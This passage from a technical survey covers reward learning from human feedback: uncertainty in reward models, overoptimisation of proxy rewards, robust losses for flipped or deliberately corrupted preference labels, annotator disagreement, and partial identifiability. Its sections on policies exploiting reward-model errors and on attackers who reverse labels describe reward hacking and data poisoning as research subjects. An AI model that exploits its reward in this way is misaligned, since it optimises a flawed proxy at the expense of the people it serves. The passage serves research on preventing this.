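A variance of 4 in the first column means a standard deviation of 2 points, but much of this variation is harmless because comparisons don't determine the overall level of each model's scores. The second column removes these differences in level. On reasoning, the lead is almost identical across the ten models, while on ordinary chat it varies with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a change of that size turns an even choice into a 77 percent preference.

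These figures probably understate the real uncertainty. The ten "models" are ten small output layers on top of one language model, Gemma-2B-it, which the researchers froze before training the ten layers together. All ten therefore lack any information about a response that the shared model doesn't capture.

Banerjee and colleagues show the effect of ignoring differences in how uncertain the scores are, using an example with three possible responses. The worst response also has by far the least certain score, so it often appears to be the best. The starting policy picks each response a third of the time. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of noisy scores and optimised policies for each set. Policies that ignored the scores' variances ended up worse than the starting policy 39 percent of the time, compared with 0.15 percent for policies that gave less weight to uncertain scores.

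The example favours the paper's case because it makes the worst response the most uncertain one. It also counts how often a policy gets worse, but not by how much. It doesn't show that averaging fails, because the policies that lost had optimised the raw scores, and a posterior mean with a reasonable prior would already have given the uncertain response a lower score. The example does show that a system can't compute that posterior mean without information about how reliable each score is.

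### Overoptimisation

The optimizer's curse predicts that a policy's true reward will fall short of its proxy reward. In practice, the true reward can even start to fall as optimisation continues, while the proxy keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward, a stand-in for the true one. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these. They then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model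 itself.

They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed the curves

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses, and falls back to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 responses, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

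The gold reward peaked higher with larger proxies and with more comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early and did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

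Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the curve to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from short answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Simple noise cannot explain the fall. If every score were the gold reward plus a normally distributed error of the same variance, the shrinkage formula above would apply to all responses equally, and a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold reward.

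Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve from reinforcement learning to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. The curve's error was half that of a simpler quadratic fit. Banerjee and colleagues measured how often ordinary training left a language model worse than it started, according to a reward model trained on human preferences. As they loosened the limit on how far the policy could move, this probability rose from 16 to 38 percent for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 28 to 64 percent for one with 7 billion. However, their proxy was weak and matched people's choices on only 58.6 percent of held-out comparisons.

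Aouad and colleagues measured how much additional comparisons help. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on new prompts. This maximum grew roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises that square root by only 40 percent. The trend held when they randomly flipped a third of the labels.

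Their theory treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that case, no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by no more than σ · √(2 ln n). So the slow growth that limits how badly noise can mislead a selector also limits how much good responses can help it. The practical advice is to let K grow in step with ln(pM): a smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

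The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation and ln M explained 99.0 percent. The close fit is a little surprising, because in the theory a comparison provides no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalise to new responses.

### Small errors, large regret

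Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error or by how often it picks the response people preferred, but neither measure gives a useful bound on regret.

Suppose a language model can give 10,000 responses to a prompt, all equally likely under the reference policy. The reward model correctly scores 9,999 of them at 0. The last one is truly worth −10, but the model scores it at +10. The average error is 0.002 points, and a test on 1,000 random pairs would probably never include the bad response. With a KL penalty of β = 1, however, the best policy for this reward model gives the bad response

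exp(10) / (exp(10) + 9,999) = 69 percent

of the time. Its proxy return is 6.9 and its true return −6.9, when the reference policy would have earned almost exactly 0.

The average error is misleading because it weights each response by how often the reference policy produces it, and training then shifts those weights toward responses the reward model scores too highly. A guarantee has to cover the largest error instead. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the policy that scores best on the proxy has a regret of at most 2ε in a one-step problem like this one, but nobody can check the error on every response a language model might write.

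The KL penalty did not prevent the failure either. The final policy has a KL divergence of 5.7 from the reference, about the same as choosing the best of 800 responses. But best-of-800 would produce the bad response only 8 percent of the time, because that response must first appear among the 800. Gao and colleagues likewise caution against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, because a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

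*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even when a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, training with it can improve the true reward arbitrarily slowly. Accuracy depends only on the ranking, and if the scores are nearly equal, the training gradient is close to zero. A less accurate model with more widely spaced scores can produce a better policy in the same time, at least until the policy begins to exploit the model's errors.

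Where developers measure a reward model's accuracy also matters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved a language model's true reward, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted this improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, which correlated negatively with it.

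## Learning from noisy and conflicting human judgements

A reward fitted to comparisons depends on an assumption about how people answer. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for mistakes, but only ones that become rarer as the gap in reward between the two options widens. Aouad and colleagues flipped a third of the labels in this way, and these mistakes need no correction because the fitting procedure accounts for them. Problems arise when people's answers don't follow the formula.

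| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | An annotator clicks the wrong button | Estimate how often this happens and correct the loss |
| Systematic bias | Annotators favour longer answers | Model the bias, or change the question |
| Corrupted labels | Someone reverses a batch of labels on purpose | Find the suspect comparisons, or limit their influence |
| Real disagreement | Two annotators want different things | Keep their rewards apart and decide how to weigh them |

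Developers can do harm by misjudging why people's judgements conflict. If they treat real disagreement as mistakes, training will remove the minority's view. If they instead take mistakes for real disagreement, they will build reward models for groups that don't exist.

### Random flips

Suppose annotators report the opposite of their preference in a share e of comparisons, regardless of the options. Let p be the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers A to B. A then wins a reported comparison either when the person prefers A and reports it correctly, or when the person prefers B and slips:

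observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

If the better option is truly preferred with probability p = 0.95 and each label is flipped with probability e = 0.1, the observed win rate is 0.86. The true reward gap is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, but a fit that ignores the flipped labels gives ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82. More comparisons will not correct this, because the estimate converges to 1.82.

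Large gaps shrink more than small ones. At p = 0.6, the gap falls only from 0.41 to 0.32, whereas the fitted gap can't exceed ln 9 = 2.20, however large the true gap is. The better option still gets the higher score, but the trade-offs change. Under the true rewards, more than seven advantages of the smaller size are needed to make up for one flaw of the larger size, while six are enough under the fitted rewards.

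Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, corrected the loss to remove this distortion. Let Δ be the model's reward gap in favour of the option that the annotator reported as better, and let σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). The ordinary loss is L(Δ) = −ln σ(Δ). The robust loss is

[(1 − e) · L(Δ) − e · L(−Δ)] / (1 − 2e).

In the example, a model with the correct gap of 2.94 has an ordinary loss of 0.05 on a correct label and 3.00 on a reversed one. The robust loss is −0.32 on the correct label and 3.36 on the reversed one. With nine correct labels for each reversed one, the robust loss averages 0.05, the same as the ordinary loss on clean labels. The two are equal for any gap the model assigns, so on average the robust loss leads to the same reward as clean data would.

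A popular alternative, label smoothing, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one: (1 − e) · L(Δ) + e · L(−Δ). This discourages overconfidence, but it shrinks the gap a second time. When the observed win rate is 0.86, the best-fitting prediction is 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.1 = 0.79, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.31.

Chowdhury and colleagues applied the correction mainly to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. If π is the best policy for some reward, then that reward must be β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, so

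Δ = β · [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))],

and training can adjust the policy directly to reduce the loss.

In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40 percent of which they had reversed at random. A separate sentiment model supplied the gold reward. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for label smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. When they instead trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. Label smoothing can therefore help in practice, even though it has the wrong target.

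Their theory predicts that reaching the same accuracy with a noise rate of e takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as it would without noise. That is 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4.

### Guessing the flip rate

The robust loss needs a value for e. If the observed win rate is 0.86, the fit depends on the assumed rate as follows.

| Assumed flip rate | Corrected win rate | Fitted gap |
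|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.13 | 0.99 | 4.29 |
| 0.20 | 1.10 | No finite value |

If the guessed rate is too low, part of the distortion remains, but a guess that is too high is more dangerous because the corrected win rate can exceed 1, and the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows. Even with the right rate, this happens for any pair that annotators judged only once, since its observed win rate is 0 or 1. To prevent this, the model must not be able to fit each pair separately, so the proof by Chowdhury and colleagues assumes bounded parameters.

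The data do set an upper limit on the flip rate e. Flips keep every win rate between e and 1 − e, so a reliably measured win rate of 0.86 rules out a flip rate above 0.14. The flip rate in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for ordinary DPO.

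A robust loss that corrects for flipped preference labels can increase error when no labels were flipped. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated clean comparisons and found that the relative error in the learned reward weights was 0.16 with the ordinary loss and 0.45 with the robust one.

### A few bad labels

A single flip rate treats every comparison alike. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead assume that most labels are sound and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R3M, gives each comparison i its own offset δᵢ and minimises

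Σ [−ln σ(Δᵢ + δᵢ) + λ · |δᵢ|]

over the reward and the offsets together. A positive offset explains away a surprising answer without changing the reward, but each unit of offset costs λ. This is an L1 penalty, meaning a charge proportional to absolute size. Even a tiny offset costs something, so most offsets stay at exactly zero.

Training alternates between two steps. With the reward fixed, the best offset is

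δᵢ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − Δᵢ, 0).

With the offsets fixed, the algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step on the reward. The offsets add almost no computing cost.

R3M caps the influence of any one answer on the reward at λ. In ordinary training, that influence is 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.05 for an answer the model gave a 95 percent probability and 0.95 for one it gave 5 percent. With λ = 0.3, the observed win rate of 0.86 leads to a fitted gap of 2.97, close to the true 2.94. But if nobody had flipped any labels and the win rate were 0.95, the same λ would give a gap of 4.13. Choosing λ is therefore another way of guessing how much noise there is.

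Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, using a program instead of people to compare clips. They added three kinds of noise. "Random" noise makes close comparisons less reliable, "short-sighted" noise gives more weight to the end of each clip, and "perverse" noise reverses the clearest comparisons. The table shows returns at the heaviest setting of each, as a share of the return from training on the true reward.

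| Robot | Random: ordinary loss / R3M | Short-sighted: ordinary loss / R3M | Perverse: ordinary loss / R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.36 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M did better in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot, noise type and noise level. But many of its leads were small compared with the variation between runs, and the researchers tuned both methods using the true return, which a real developer doesn't have. Both methods failed when perverse noise reversed about a quarter of the labels.

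They also applied R3M to DPO with Llama-2 7B, using unaltered human comparisons. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results on 800 prompts per task. R3M raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9 to 64.1 percent for dialogue and from 57.7 to 62.1 percent for summaries. Discarding suspect comparisons and retraining did slightly better on summaries but took twice as much training. R3M gave non-zero offsets to 1.2 percent of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8 percent of the summary comparisons, and Claude's judgements matched the human labels on those comparisons less often than on the rest.

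R3M's guarantee is limited because its error bound includes the fraction of labels that are bad, so the bound shrinks to zero only if bad labels become rarer as the dataset grows. Luo and colleagues object that the share of wrong labels in real preference data stays about the same. Their method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the label, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. In a simulation where only clear-cut labels were wrong, it flagged 95 percent of the wrong labels and 0.8 percent of the correct ones. A method with L1-penalised offsets like R3M's flagged 99 percent of the wrong labels, but also 35 percent of the correct ones.

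Detecting bad labels was much harder with a real language model. Luo and colleagues reversed between 10 and 30 percent of about 20,000 comparisons, and their method caught only 30 or 31 percent of the reversed labels. Still, with 30 percent of labels reversed, the model it trained won 55 percent of the time against a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. Robust DPO won 40 percent, even though it was given the true flip rate. The new method also won 53 percent when no labels were reversed, so part of its advantage does not come from detecting reversed labels.

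No method can reliably identify flipped labels from one answer per comparison unless the gap in true reward between the two options, Δ, is large. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, even someone who knew the true reward would misclassify it with probability 1/(1 + exp(|Δ|)), which is 27 percent at a gap of 1 and 5 percent at a gap of 2.94. Finding every flip among 20,000 comparisons requires gaps of about ln 20,000, or roughly 10.

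### Deliberate corruption when bad outcomes matter most

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can choose which labels to reverse. After each run, a person compares it with a fixed reference run. The attacker sees the answer and may reverse it, up to C times in K runs. The system maximises the average return over the worst fraction α of its runs. This objective is a form of conditional value at risk, but it covers chance in the environment under one reward, not a range of reward hypotheses.

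A false label does most damage when it concerns features about which the system has little other evidence. Before seeing each answer, the algorithm therefore computes a score u for how unfamiliar the run's features are, and gives the comparison a weight of min(1, χ/u), where χ is a fixed threshold. This limits how far C false labels can move the reward estimate. Apart from smaller terms and logarithms, total regret is at most of order

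(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d · C / (κ · α),

where d is the number of reward features and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that relates reward gaps to choice probabilities. Moving from the average over all runs (α = 1) to the worst fifth (α = 0.2) multiplies the first term by 2.2 and the corruption term by 5. The corruption term grows faster because a run in the worst fifth counts five times as much as it would in a plain average, so an error about that run does too.

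Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a small simulated problem with nine possible controllers, 6,000 runs and 20 reversed labels. Under four kinds of attack, its total regret was between 2,600 and 2,700, about half that of a version without the weights. A third version that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either. Under heavier attack, however, the true reward fell outside its confidence set in every trial. Protecting against corruption can therefore add more regret than the corruption itself, at least over a few thousand runs.

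### Errors that point the same way

Random flips leave the better option ahead, but biased flips may reverse the order. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a more general model with two flip rates that can both vary between comparisons. Suppose A is the longer answer and 40 percent of people truly prefer it. If annotators who prefer A reject it 2 percent of the time, and those who prefer the other answer choose A 30 percent of the time, A's observed win rate is 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 57 percent, and the reward model wrongly learns to rank A higher.

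Correcting for the wrong kind of label noise can be worse than not correcting at all. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared methods on labels whose chance of being flipped depended on response length. At flip rates of 20 percent and above, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO.

Attitudes to risk are another source of systematic error. Most reward learning assumes that people value a gamble at its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, replaced this with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. In this model, people feel losses more strongly than gains and give too much weight to rare events. An outcome worth x more or less than a reference point has a subjective value of

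x^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

Each probability p is also replaced by a weight, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). If γ = 0.69, a typical value for losses, a 1 percent chance of a collision counts as if it were 5.7 percent.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for a collision, and a person compares routes with either a 1 percent collision risk or none. The expected loss on a risky route is 0.01, but the person treats the 1 percent risk as 0.057 and weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily, so they act as if it were 0.057 × 2.25 = 0.13. A learner that assumes expected utility will conclude that a collision is a loss of 13 points. If the robot later faces a 50 percent risk, the learner will predict an aversion about six times as strong as the person's own.

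Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians. They ran each possible action 50 times per scene to find its range of outcomes, then generated comparisons from artificial users. A learner that estimated the reward and the risk attitudes together had much lower regret than one that assumed expected utility when the users followed prospect theory, but the simpler learner did better when they followed expected utility. No human took part, so the study shows how a wrong model affects regret but not which model fits real users of robots. It also measures regret as if the users' risk attitudes were correct. A designer might prefer to keep the learned reward and discard the distorted probabilities, which is possible when the model separates the two.

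### Disagreement and hidden context

People sometimes give conflicting answers because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. The paper describes a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, US financial aid for low-income students. Suppose the students value the chatbot's two possible responses as follows.

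| Students | Answer mentions the grant | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| High-income (80 percent) | 9 | 10 |
| Low-income (20 percent) | 10 | −10 |
| Average | 9.2 | 6 |

The answer that mentions the grant is better on average but wins only 20 percent of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit scores it 1.39 points below the other answer, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. A comparison records which answer a student prefers but not by how much, so a low-income student's loss of 20 points counts no more than another student's gain of 1.

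Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context affects people's comparisons, the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another option. They also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree when hidden context affects every option in the same random way, as ordinary mistakes might. Under Borda count, annotators can also sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

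Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the model output a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In the simplest version, response A has a mean μ_A and a standard deviation s_A, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement or other hidden context. It remains even with unlimited data, unlike the uncertainty that posteriors and ensembles measure. The share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the means, r², shows how much of the picture the model's input captures.

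The researchers tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, where annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied. The simplest version of the method had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined, so it detected that information was missing. The researchers then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to break a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model did so 25 percent of the time. A second version of the method, which assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, did so 32 percent of the time when it ranked responses by their mean score. Ranking by the bottom 1 percent of each response's score distribution cut this to 13 percent, with 66 percent accuracy on helpfulness, compared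 with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from caution about contested responses, though the researchers did not train a chatbot to confirm it.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the comparisons into groups and learns a separate reward model for each. It then looks for the policy under which the worst-off group's average reward is highest. In the example, the worse-off group gets a reward of 9 if the chatbot mentions the grant and −10 if it doesn't, so the chatbot mentions it.

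This result depends on numbers that can't be learned from comparisons. If we add 20 points to both of the low-income students' scores, they will answer every comparison as before. But the lowest score is now 9 with the grant and 10 without it, so the max-min rule leaves out the grant. Someone has to decide how to compare one group's scores with another's. The method also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

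### Checking with repeated questions

A dataset with one answer per pair can't show whether individuals answer inconsistently or disagree with each other. Suppose A beats B in 80 percent of comparisons. Each person might choose A with 80 percent probability, or 80 percent of people might always choose A while the rest always choose B. If we ask the same person twice, the two answers agree 68 percent of the time in the first case and every time in the second. Two different people agree 68 percent of the time in both cases.

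Asking a person the same question twice can also measure the flip rate, e. If the pair has an obvious answer, two independent answers from that person differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18 percent when e = 0.1. Under Bradley–Terry alone, such contradictions should almost vanish as the gap in reward widens. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. Their "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the paper tested models only on the "much better" ones.

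*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which studies people's preferences about robot behaviour, had every participant repeat the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios. It then weighted each person's answers by how consistent they were, so a participant with unusual but stable preferences did not lose influence for disagreeing with others.

Repeating the same question exactly doesn't reveal a stable bias, so researchers also have to vary things that should make no difference, such as the wording or the order of the options. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared harm ratings that the same people gave to requests with the same meaning. In 16.7 percent of pairs, the ratings differed by more than 30 points on a scale of 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another. To test for distorted attitudes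 to risk, a researcher could keep the outcomes fixed and vary only their probabilities. Under expected utility, the fitted difference in value should change linearly with the probabilities.

Some errors pass all of these checks because a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently, and so will a careful saboteur. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to find differences in interpretation. To detect sabotage, developers can include questions whose answers they already know.

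Dropping inconsistent annotators to reduce noise also changes the overall judgements in the data. In the harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining answers would be better.

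## Measuring what the evidence leaves open

Some doubt about the reward would remain even if annotators were perfectly consistent. More answers of the same kind remove only part of this doubt, so a designer needs to identify that part before paying for more data.

### What three answers settle

Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends on how smoothly and how quietly it moves. Each feature has a weight of +1 or −1, and both values are equally probable at the start. (The weight on quietness could be −1 because people may want to hear the robot coming.) A person compares two equally quiet runs, one of which is one unit smoother. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the person chooses the smoother run with a probability of 73 percent if the weight on smoothness is +1 and 27 percent if it is −1. The ratio of these probabilities is e = 2.72, so each answer in favour of the smoother run multiplies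 the odds that the weight is +1 by 2.72. Three such answers raise the odds from 1 to e³ = 20.1, which is a posterior probability of 20.1/21.1 = 0.953.

The probability that the weight on quietness is +1 stays at 0.5, because both possible weights predict the three answers equally well. A thousand more comparisons between equally quiet runs would settle the weight on smoothness but leave this probability at 0.5.

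Features that always vary together are harder to notice. If one run is always one unit smoother and one unit quieter than the other, the answers depend only on the sum of the two weights. Suppose people like smoothness as much as they dislike quietness, so the weights are +1 and −1. The sum is zero, so people choose at random. However many times we ask, the posterior ends up evenly split between these weights and the opposite ones, −1 and +1.

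### Rewards that unlimited data cannot separate

A reward is partially identifiable if even unlimited data of a given kind would narrow it down only to a set of candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out these sets for the usual kinds of evidence. The ambiguity is harmless for a task if every reward in the set leads to the same result, such as the same optimal policies.

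| Change to the reward | Evidence it leaves unchanged | Harmless for | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every step | Comparisons of clips of equal length | Tasks of fixed length | The policy can prolong the run or cut it short |
| Multiply by a positive number | Error-free comparisons; demonstrations by a perfect expert | Finding the best policy for one reward | Training uses a KL penalty or averages several hypotheses |
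| Potential shaping | Demonstrations; comparisons of complete runs from one starting state | Finding the best policy | The discount factor changes |
| Shift reward between the possible outcomes of an action, keeping its average | Demonstrations | Finding the best policy in the same environment | The probabilities of the outcomes change |

Potential shaping, the change that made the delivery van's fuel reward safe, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Demonstrations can't reveal it because it lowers the long-term value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and a demonstrator's choice depends only on the differences between actions. Comparisons of short clips can reveal it because the additions over a clip of n steps sum to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), so clips that end in different states gain different amounts.

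Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons between clips of every length would, with unlimited data, determine the reward for every transition that can occur. This result requires people's errors to follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known noise level. The errors determine the scale of the reward. If a person prefers A to B 73 percent of the time, the formula puts the difference in reward at one point, but someone who never errs picks A every time whether the difference is one point or a hundred.

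Knowing only the order of outcomes is not enough to find the best policy when the environment involves chance. If three outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0, a coin toss between the best and the worst is better than getting the middle one for certain. If they are worth 10, 6 and 0, the coin toss is worse, though the order is the same. Most other kinds of evidence are enough, as long as the robot stays in the environment where people supplied the evidence.

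### A change of weather

Suppose a robot can take a ramp or walk round it. Walking round is worth 0. In training, the ramp leads to a dry landing 90 percent of the time and to a puddle 10 percent of the time. Two rewards fit the demonstrations equally well:

| Reward | Dry landing | Puddle | Ramp's average in training | Ramp's average if puddles occur half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | −8 | 1 | −3 |
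| Alternative | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 |

The ramp is worth 1 in training under both rewards, so an expert would use it equally often under either reward. In wet weather, the best policy for the true reward avoids the ramp, while the best policy for the alternative goes to the puddles.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If some actions have different outcome probabilities in use than in training, any average reward can be assigned to each of them, and some reward function will produce exactly those averages in the new environment while still fitting the training demonstrations perfectly. This holds even if the probabilities change very little.

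The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. Scoring only the state and the action would avoid the ambiguity, but the ramp would then be worth 1 in any weather, which is also wrong. Restricting the form of the reward narrows the posterior without adding evidence. Asking someone to compare a dry run with a wet one is better because it resolves the ambiguity immediately. Training runs can't provide that comparison for an outcome that never occurred in them.

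Combining two kinds of evidence with different gaps leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. But most kinds have similar gaps within one environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering evidence in several environments. Alice's second training map helped for the same reason.

### Putting a number on the ambiguity

The test of whether an ambiguity is harmless gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much loss the ambiguity could cause. They treat each piece of evidence as a constraint on the reward, and the rewards that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set. For a given task, they choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. They call this loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task.

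The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It computes m and M, the smallest and largest differences in return between the two policies across all feasible rewards. Its estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2.

In a small experiment, a simulated road had three lanes and three kinds of object with unknown values. Six pieces of evidence, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, left a range from −0.62 to 1.02 for the advantage of always steering right over always steering left. Because the range includes zero, the evidence did not establish which policy was better. Rob-ReL estimated the advantage at 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The true value was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, as most methods do, could have led to an error of 1.64.

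Rob-ReL also has to estimate the policies and environments from sample runs. Lazzati and Metelli proved that, with any chosen probability below 1, Rob-ReL's error is at most the uninformativeness plus ε, and that the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε². More runs of the same policies shrink ε but do not change the uninformativeness. The guarantee requires every constraint to be true, because a single mistaken comparison can exclude the true reward from the feasible set.

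### From sets to posteriors

A feasible set needs no prior probabilities and supports worst-case guarantees, but it cannot express degrees of support. The first answer about smoothness excludes a weight of −1 if we treat it as a hard constraint, whereas even three answers exclude nothing if we allow for errors.

A posterior can express degrees of support, at the price of a prior and a model of human error. In the Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning of Ramachandran and Amir, the probability that a demonstrator takes action a in state s is

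P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q(s, a, R)),

where Q(s, a, R) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and α is the demonstrator's assumed skill. The prior matters most for rewards on which the demonstrations have little bearing. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero if most states are unimportant, or one that favours extreme values if a few states are goals. For adventure games they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, since the value of picking up treasure rarely depends on whether some door is locked.

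No formula gives this posterior directly, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from it:

1. It starts from a random reward function and finds the optimal policy.
2. It proposes a small change to the reward of one state.
3. It checks whether the old policy is still optimal, and if not, repairs it with a few planning steps.
4. It accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior density to the old, or with certainty if the new density is higher.

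After many repetitions, the algorithm visits each region of reward functions in proportion to its posterior probability. The posterior's normalising constant is not needed because it cancels in the ratio in the last step.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to the number of states. They say this is no real restriction because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But with α fixed, rewards that small make all actions almost equally likely, so the proof covers only cases where the demonstrations hardly change the prior.

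Planning is still the most computationally demanding step. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids it with a sampler called ValueWalk, which proposes long-term action values and derives the rewards from them, instead of computing the values from the rewards.

### Bayesian REX

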